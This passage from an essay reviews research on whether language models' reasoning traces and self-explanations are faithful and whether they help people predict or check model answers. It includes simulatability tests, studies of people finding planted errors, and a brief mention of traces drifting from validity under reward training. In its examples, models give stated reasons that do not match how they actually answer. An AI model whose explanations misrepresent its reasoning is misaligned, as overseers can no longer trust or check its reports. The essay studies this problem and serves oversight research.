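where $T$ is the task. Nothing in this condition requires $A$ to make sense to a person. Kambhampati, who worked on both projects, compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

One result suggests that the models trained on matching traces used the traces' meaning, and the experiment doesn't show that they ignored it. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. But if the content had never mattered, a few wrong traces should have done little harm. A model could learn to use reliable traces and ignore consistently unreliable ones,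 but do badly when it can't tell which it has. Mixed data might instead make it harder for a model to learn what to write, so the explanation based on reliability needs testing too.

Models trained on matching traces also sometimes found a valid path after an invalid trace. This happened in about 2% of correct answers on familiar mazes, but in a test with a smaller training set, it rose to almost half of correct answers on the hardest mazes. One illegal step in a trace of several thousand tokens makes the whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace may still have guided the model most of the way.

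Further training that rewarded correct paths could widen the gap. In one model, trained on a more open type of maze, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Korbak and colleagues worry about this kind of drift in reasoning models. However, another model's traces stayed valid under the same training.

Trace length was also an unreliable sign of difficulty. Harder mazes got longer traces when they were of the type used in training (rank correlation 0.98), but on an unfamiliar type the correlation was 0.02. In a related experiment, a model solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, and it often wrote until it ran out of space. A reader who takes a long trace as a sign of careful thought could easily be misled.

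### What this implies for larger models

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues write that intermediate tokens don't need to have a meaning that people can interpret, but they don't rule out that some do. When a trace does make sense, they think this may be a coincidence of the training data. Their group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objects to calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" traces because those names presuppose that the tokens record reasoning or thinking.

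Learning from human text makes large language models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense, so when they do, it is more than coincidence. The maze models began with random parameters and did not learn from human text. In METR's experiments, language models nearly always wrote out the steps they could not do without. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, and report largely consistent results. They acknowledge that its unknown earlier training makes these results harder to interpret.

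Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that failures of small, open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further, saying that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would and citing the chain of thought the company had released for a mathematical proof. The released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a text can show that the proof is sound, but it is poor evidence of how the model found it.

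Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens, which the model computes with, from reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading those tokens as English. Training on R1's traces tests the tokens, while the ratings concern the text, so R1's traces can do well in training and badly in the ratings without contradiction. The results also don't show that making a trace more readable makes it worse for training, because the four kinds differ in length and content as well as readability.

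Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing explanations for users separately from the traces used to train models. This makes sense for readability, but it risks the problem seen in the Chauveau example, where the separate text supported a different answer. Someone would have to check the explanation against the trace, and even a perfect match would show only that the explanation describes the trace accurately.

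### Brevity and writing for a reader

In the Collard example, ratings for understanding the model's conclusion rise as the traces get shorter, from 3.31 for the raw trace to 4.86 for the correct one. So brevity alone can't explain why people rated JANUS's control text below its replies. The scores aren't comparable across the two studies, since Belcamino and colleagues mixed different kinds of text in each form, while Bhambri and colleagues showed each person only one kind.

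Another possible explanation is that JANUS writes its replies for users and its control text for its own use. Bhambri and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Rewriting R1's traces for readers improved their ratings but also made them much shorter. The best-rated traces follow a stiff template that the researchers designed for a program to check, not for people to read.

The prompt for the post-hoc explanations asked for a detailed explanation, and the version in the 2025 paper also asked for one that was clear, concise and easy to understand. Yet the printed examples read like someone preparing to answer. One includes speculation that the user "might be testing my ability to logically parse timelines", and another includes a reminder to stay concise. People still rated these texts far above the raw traces, so self-talk doesn't seem to be why they rated the traces lower.

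A better explanation may be that people like text that gives them the fact they need to check the answer. In the Collard question, the reader has a list of dates and an answer. The correct trace gives the one line that supports the answer, while the raw trace includes several irrelevant lines. This explanation would also fit JANUS, whose replies give evidence for an answer while its inner speech doesn't, and the search-and-rescue study, where people preferred a few relevant facts to a long list of rules.

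If this is right, a short trace with the wrong fact should lose its appeal once a reader checks it. The incorrect trace for Collard has the same form as the correct one but cites his membership of the Socialist Party from 1969 to 1992, decades before he entered the European Parliament. Anyone who compares the dates will see the mistake, but a reader who rates the trace for clarity without comparing them might well give it a 5.

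## Tests of whether readers can predict the agent

A rating records what a reader thinks of an explanation, which may differ from what the reader has learned about the agent. A simulatability test measures the learning more directly, by having the reader predict the agent's decisions. It typically has four steps:

1. The reader studies some inputs and the decisions the system made on them.
2. The reader predicts the system's decisions on other inputs.
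3. The reader studies the first set again, this time with explanations.
4. The reader predicts again, and the researchers compare both rounds with what the system actually did.

The gain from the explanations is

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. Suppose readers predict 200 decisions by the expenses agent and get 130 right without explanations and 150 right with them. Accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, so the gain is 10 points. A study that measured only the 75% would credit the explanations with much that readers already knew about expenses.

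*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the decision on a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the decision and an explanation, and predicts the decision on an altered input. For example, a reader might learn that a hotel claim went to a manager because it exceeded the limit outside London, then predict the decision if the hotel were in London.

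### Explanations that give away the answer

A forward simulation test is flawed if the reader sees an explanation of the same decision they have to predict. An explanation such as "The claim is £52 over the limit, so it goes to a manager" states the decision, so the reader can predict it without learning anything that applies to the next claim.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They count an explanation as leaking if a predictor can work out the decision from the explanation alone, without the input. One of their questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this will choose "exhaustion" from the list of answers. The researchers calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations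 and take the plain average:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

An invented example shows the effect:

| Explanations | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | 40 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60 | 95 | 35 points |

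The uncorrected gain is 35 points, but the corrected score is (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points.

Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider a leak a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. But the corrected score gives equal weight to leaking and non-leaking cases, so when 97% of cases leak, half the score depends on the other 3%. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leaks can overwhelm the correction. A simpler remedy is to explain one set of decisions and test readers on another.

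### Controlled tests with students

Hase and Bansal (2020) used this remedy in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which reports the first experiments with people to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. They also measured accuracy without explanations and made participants answer every question. They included equal numbers of right and wrong decisions by the system, so someone who ignored the system and always gave the true answer would score only 50%.

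The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the output of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or classified census records by whether the person earned over $50,000. The explanations came from algorithms and consisted mostly of weights, rules and examples. Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added, first by type of data and then by type of test.

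| Explanation | Reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for influential words or fields (LIME) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| A rule that usually guarantees the decision (Anchor) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| A similar known example (Prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that would flip the decision (Decision Boundary) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
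| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The only statistically significant changes among the 20 were for LIME on income (p = 0.014) and the similar example on altered inputs (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average, and neither of the two would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Most of the estimates have margins of error of 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed useful gains. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

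To predict an agent's decision, readers need an explanation that applies to the new case. In one failure, a network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the rule-based explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as its only condition. Participants then had to predict the rating for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and other words had changed too. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help them.

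Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the best rated but didn't clearly improve prediction. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more helpful for predicting the system, though they couldn't rule out a modest link.

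### Whether readers' predictions come true

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if such expectations turn out to be right:

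$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predictions that match the model's answers}}{\text{all predictions the explanation supports}}$$

GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't. The explanation is sensible and might be true of Casablanca, but it gives readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 will answer.

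The researchers had language models write new questions related to each explanation. For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, three paid annotators judged what each explanation implied about each new question. They had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge to fill gaps. If the explanation implied no answer, the question didn't count. For a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a user, GPT-4 replaced the annotators.

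| Task and predictor | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, people | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing replies, GPT-4 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference. This is surprising if one expects a chain of thought to reveal more about the decision than a later explanation does, because the chain of thought influences the decision.

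Precision has no baseline without explanations, so it doesn't measure how much the explanations improved readers' predictions. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the new questions were about as hard, a reader who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations would have matched the models about three quarters of the time, not far below the average precision of 79.8%. The explanations still influenced the predictions. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

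Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations for plausibility, meaning factual accuracy and coherence. The correlation between plausibility and precision was close to zero (0.01 to 0.02), whereas different people's plausibility ratings correlated at almost 0.4. The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive. The result supports this conclusion, but the true correlation could be higher than the measured one, because each precision score is based on few predictions and the resulting random error pulls the correlation towards zero.

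### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline of predictions made without an explanation. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a StrategyQA question and the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, and predicted its answer to a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Answering a second time may have made people somewhat more confident, but if the explanations caused even half of this rise, they worsened calibration. Hong and Roth say the results show that explanations help people understand the model, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

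The volunteers' comments suggest when explanations helped. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a reader could apply this directly to a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations didn't cover the condition that had changed. A few made predictions worse. One volunteer read that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than some other jobs, inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous, and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

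The search-and-rescue participants, by contrast, predicted much better with some explanations than with others. People can often guess GPT-4's answer to a factual question just by knowing the fact, but general knowledge doesn't help much in guessing how an invented agent will search a grid of rooms, so a good explanation can improve their predictions more.

### Which step depends on which

Those experiments used explanations from classifiers or from older language models. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed people raw traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and asked them to identify which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

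To establish the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. They removed random variation from the model's choice of words. A sentence $s_t$ depends on an earlier sentence $s_c$ if

$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1} \text{ without } s_c)$$

where $M$ is the model, $q$ is the problem, and $\not\approx$ means that the two resulting sentences differ in meaning. Another language model judged the difference, and the researchers used only clear cases.

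Eighty people with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions about traces for school-level mathematics problems. Each question asked which of four earlier sentences affected a later one. Only one did, and a hint showed how the later sentence would begin without it. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

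Participants' average score combines very different results for the models, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so sentences that looked relevant may have drawn people away from the right one. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so the gap may be partly due to which questions happened to be included.

Two of the questions show what the test measures. In a problem about dance classes, the sentence "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on an earlier sentence proposing to calculate 25% of 16, which most people chose. In a problem about a runner, "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might well choose the sentence that first mentions the 60 metres, but the problem also gives that figure, so the model can still find it without that sentence. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed how the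 model continued, though not necessarily its final answer.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't tell which sentences affect what a model writes next, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how it reached its answer. Participants probably looked for the sentence that supplied the information, whereas the test counted any influence on the next sentence. Levy and colleagues conclude that nobody should take such traces at face value, which is sound advice for anyone who wants to edit a trace or blame an error on one line of it.

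### Language models in place of readers

Many researchers have a language model make the predictions instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. The altered version of each question used another real record that differed in at most two details. Five language models predicted the answers to 7,000 altered questions, with and without the explanation of the original answer.

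High accuracy without explanations leaves little room for improvement, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of errors. Across the 18 models, the reduction in errors ranged from 11% to 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion using raw traces from the Qwen 3 models instead of explanations written for users. Setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason more made its explanations slightly more predictive, but doing the same with GPT-5.2 did not.

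Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car must either carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle would lead readers to predict that it would carry on again.

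Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This is close to the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson recommended for people.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
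| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But another model's explanation gave roughly nine tenths of the gain. A different model that had reached the same answer, perhaps for similar reasons, could therefore supply most of what made these explanations useful.

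Some of the gain may also come from correcting a common error. Without explanations, the predictors often expected the altered detail to change the answer when it didn't. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of such cases without explanations and 20% with them. An explanation could reduce this error simply by arguing firmly for the first answer. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12.

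The paper treats normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the agent. A false explanation can also help, as the booking assistant's did, so the results are better evidence that the explanations are useful to other language models than that they are faithful.

It is uncertain whether results from tests that use language models as readers carry over to people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but all of them followed strict rules about what an explanation implied. Hong and Roth let people guess freely, and their language model matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 points for their weaker model and about 15 for their stronger one, but by only 2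 for people. The models could decline to predict, so they may have gained partly by answering more often.

A language model can also predict a decision by ignoring the explanation and solving the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with classifiers that, for example, sort news articles by topic or short biographies by occupation. Half of the classifiers' decisions in the test were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Given only a task description and the category names, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which suggests that one model can predict another partly by being similar to it.

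When predictors could see the category names, explanations made little difference to their scores, whatever the quality of the explanations. For a classifier choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another used "scholarship" and "professor", but both led to the same average score. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stops a predictor from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. The highest-scoring explanation under this rule only revealed, for example, that Class 1 meant "surgeon", which explains nothing about the classifier.

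Poché and colleagues used predictors with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning traces, so stronger predictors might make better use of explanations. Their warning still applies to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which estimates how useful explanations are to people by training a predictor with the same architecture as the model it predicts.

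### Prediction and understanding

Prediction is a demanding test because readers have to apply the stated reason to a new case, where a vague or false reason will often fail. But readers can also predict correctly from general knowledge. Testing them on equal numbers of the system's right and wrong decisions helps control for this, as does measuring how accurately they predict without explanations.

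A reader can also understand a reason and still predict badly. In Chen and colleagues' study, one model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The method is clearly to compare lifespans, but a reader can't predict whether the model will answer that turtles outlive sharks without knowing what lifespans it would give them. The annotators disagreed about whether the explanation implied any answer to that question. Some models are also inconsistent. Mayne and colleagues calculate that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of only 78%, because the model sometimes answers differently.

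A precise explanation may still support predictions about only a few questions. "Muslims do not consume pork" supports predictions about fewer questions than "Humans do not consume meat". Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's breadth and its precision. A narrow explanation may be enough for an employee with one rejected claim, but an engineer would want one that covers the agent's other decisions.

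A reader can also predict a decision correctly without judging whether it is right. Someone could learn from the expenses agent's traces to predict every claim it sends to a manager without noticing that it had misread a receipt.

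## Tests of whether traces help people check answers

People who read a trace often want to know whether the agent is right, and being able to predict its behaviour doesn't tell them that. In a checking test, people see a problem and a model's answer, which is sometimes wrong. They either judge whether the answer is correct or use it to give their own. Researchers vary the text that comes with the answer and measure how often people judge or answer correctly. They usually also ask people how helpful the text was.

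People checking answers can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Someone who rejects everything catches every wrong answer, so a test has to count false alarms as well. It also needs to include enough wrong answers, because if a model is right 95% of the time, people who accept every answer without reading anything will score 95%.

### Answers alone, full traces and summaries

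Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One question asked which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Each person had a chatbot next to the questions and had to consult it at least once per question. There were three groups:

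- The answer-only group (187 people) saw only the chatbot's answer.
- The full-trace group (183 people) saw the whole trace first and then had to press a button to see the answer.
- The summary group (189 people) saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

The researchers chose questions on which the models scored five out of ten, so someone who always copied the chatbot would score about 5.

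| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Length of session in minutes | 43 | 51 | 59 |

Fernandes and colleagues preregistered a prediction that either kind of trace would raise scores, but neither did. The full-trace group scored significantly lower than the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Both trace groups trusted the chatbot more and enjoyed using it more than the answer-only group did.

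The comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is the most reliable, because both used GPT-5. Their scores differed by 0.07 questions, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the summaries are unlikely to have raised scores by even a quarter of a question. The summary group also took 16 minutes longer, partly because it had extra rating questions to answer.

The low score of the full-trace group is harder to interpret. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model. The two models scored the same on the ten questions, but gpt-oss-20b may have argued for its wrong answers more persuasively or handled follow-up questions less well. The groups also differed in the button, which Fernandes and colleagues intended to make people think before seeing the answer. They argue that it should have helped,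 in which case full traces lowered scores by more than the measured difference. But the button also let people skip the answer, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the trace. A cleaner test would show some people one model's full traces and others summaries of the same traces, with the answer visible to everyone.

The full-trace group scored 5.46, significantly higher than the model's 5, although the paper's discussion also says that the group performed at the model's level. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot raised or lowered people's scores.

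How people said they worked may explain why traces helped so little. In the full-trace group, 35% used the chatbot as their main source of answers, and 21% formed their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. In the summary group, 27.5% relied mainly on the chatbot, and 29% formed their own answer first and then compared. These differences could be due to chance. About one in ten people in the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

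### Fluent text and overconfidence

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". When an argument is smoothly written, readers can mistake that ease for a sign that they have understood the problem or that the argument is right. A manager might read that the hotel limit is £180 a night, that two nights make £360, and that £412 is therefore too much. Each step is easy to agree with, so the manager may feel they have checked the claim even if they never opened the receipt. People can also credit themselves with knowledge that came from a helper. According to earlier research that Fernandes and colleagues cite, even explanations with no real content can affect trust.

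Their own results fit this account less well than their conclusions suggest. If fluent traces made people overconfident, the trace groups should have given higher estimates of their scores, but all three groups estimated about eight out of ten, with differences well within chance. Confidence in individual answers was also similar, at 81, 81 and 83 on a scale from 0 to 100. The full-trace group overestimated its scores the most because people in it got fewer questions right and didn't notice they had done worse. So the traces didn't clearly make people more confident.

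This failure to notice was common to all the groups, even though the researchers had promised a small bonus to anyone who estimated their score exactly. The Brier score measures how well confidence matches results:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $c_i$ is the person's confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The average score was 0.289 with the answer only, 0.296 with a summary and 0.342 with a full trace, so all three groups would have scored better on average by saying 50% every time. People were only 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, whichever text they saw.

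Fernandes and colleagues used a mediation analysis to look for the cause of the overestimation. This kind of analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between, in this case trust or enjoyment. The part that passes through enjoyment is

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b = 0.45 \times 0.15 \approx 0.07$$

where $a$ is how much a trace raised enjoyment and $b$ is how much overestimation rose with enjoyment among people with the same level of trust. Both are in standard deviations. The indirect effect was statistically significant, while the one through trust was not. The researchers conclude that people took a pleasant interaction as evidence that they were doing well.

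The effect of enjoyment is small, though. One standard deviation of overestimation is about two questions, so enjoyment accounts for about 0.14 of a question. The full-trace group overestimated by 0.70 questions more than the answer-only group, so about four fifths of the difference comes from other causes. In the analysis, trust and enjoyment account for the whole effect of summaries, but that effect was only 0.22 questions and could be due to chance.

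The analysis also can't establish the direction of causation, because people may have enjoyed the session more if they thought they had done well. Trust and enjoyment were closely correlated (0.65), and trust had a significant indirect effect when the researchers analysed it alone. The enjoyment scale covers interest, excitement and novelty, which are not the same as ease of reading. The mediation analysis is compatible with the fluency explanation but is weak evidence for it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest a better test that would vary a text's fluency while keeping its length the same.

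They also asked people how carefully they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI. People who reported doing this more tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). So a developer shouldn't rely on users' own reports of whether they check an agent's work.

### Finding planted errors

The format of a trace may matter as well as its length. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and tested how well people could find mistakes in each. The problems came from three benchmarks covering school arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that need several pieces of information. They kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine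 of these problems.

The researchers recruited fifty participants in university classes, and each participant checked one problem in all six formats. Some of the six traces contained a planted error and the rest were correct. People could name the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't determine where it was. The last answer counts in the table as noticing an error, or as a false alarm if the trace was correct.

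| Format | Noticed the error | Named the right step, among those who named one | False alarms on correct traces | Voted most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
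| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The remaining five people saw no difference between the formats. (The "direct answer" prompt didn't ask for reasoning, but its output must have contained steps too, since people had to pick one.)

People noticed 92% to 96% of errors in every format, but the format made much more difference to whether they could find the error. With plain steps, 95% of those who named a step chose the right one, compared with 57% for plans and 52% for templates. A gap this large is unlikely to be pure chance, although Lim and colleagues report no significance tests and the errors came from only nine problems.

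Lim and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but check better with simpler traces. Decompositions, which break a problem into smaller questions, worked about as well as plain steps for finding the error (19 of 21 against 21 of 22). The overall preference for plans over plain steps rests on two votes. People's sense of which formats helped them find errors also matched the measured results quite well. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose decompositions, 10 plain steps and only 5 plans.

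The mismatch is clearer for confidence. Sixteen people said plans made them most confident about whether to trust the reasoning, while four chose plain steps. This confidence seems misplaced, since plans were among the worst formats for finding an error.

The paper also emphasises that false alarms were 2.7 times as common with smaller questions as with plain steps (5 of 24 versus 2 of 26), but this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, it would matter a lot in practice, because most of an agent's decisions are usually right. Suppose an expenses agent handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and a checker catches 46 of the mistakes in either format. The checker would also flag about 73 correct claims at the false-alarm rate for plain steps, and about 198 at the rate for smaller questions.

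For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the two formats that use smaller questions and templates. The scores for these formats therefore include a type of problem that the others don't, which makes the comparison less fair. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could spot errors by comparing versions. Someone with a single trace would probably notice fewer errors. Even participants who found the step with the error identified the kind of error only 39% of the time, and in none of the 12 cases where the trace was a plan.

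Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on 400 moral scenarios with pictures, using model reasoning altered to omit something, contradict itself or include something invented. People often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with the verdict. Omissions, which Lim and colleagues did not plant, were the most common error in the natural reasoning of six models, and neither people nor models caught them reliably.

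### Traces designed for checking

Training may be part of the reason some traces are hard to check. In 2024, OpenAI reported that training a language model for correctness alone made its solutions harder for people to check. It proposed prover-verifier training, in which one model writes solutions, a smaller model learns to check them, and the first model is also rewarded for solutions the smaller one can verify. Reasoning models also learn mostly from rewards for correct answers, which may be one reason people rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces below summaries of them.

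Another approach is to change how a model presents its reasoning without training it further. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted a model to write self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it relies on and a partial result. Readers could click on part of a step to highlight the earlier parts it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would keep the steps before it and rewrite the rest.

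Eighty people each checked four answers to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong. One group saw the new format and the other saw an ordinary chain of thought.

| Measure | Self-contained steps (37 people) | Ordinary chain of thought (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly as right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
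| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 | 24 |
| Wrong answers put right by their feedback, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the self-contained steps significantly easier to use and more useful. But on average they judged answers and corrected mistakes less well than people who used the ordinary chain. Neither difference was significant, so the new format may have made no difference or even helped a little. Still, only about a third of the people who used it recognised any mistake, compared with more than half of the others. The groups may also have seen different mistakes, because the model wrote separate solutions in each format.

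Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure. Self-contained steps have to repeat information that ordinary chains leave implicit, so these traces were about three times as long (1,089 tokens against 345). Repeating the context saves checkers from searching for it, but gives them more text in which to look for a mistake.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They had language models build interactive web pages that presented an existing chain of thought as text, program code or a graph. The study had 125 participants.

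| Interface | Errors detected | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60.0 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60.0 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

People also preferred the graph, so perceived usefulness matched measured performance. The gain of 12 percentage points is large enough to be useful, and people took slightly less time. But people can raise their detection rate by flagging more of everything, so the graph's value also depends on how many false alarms people make with it.

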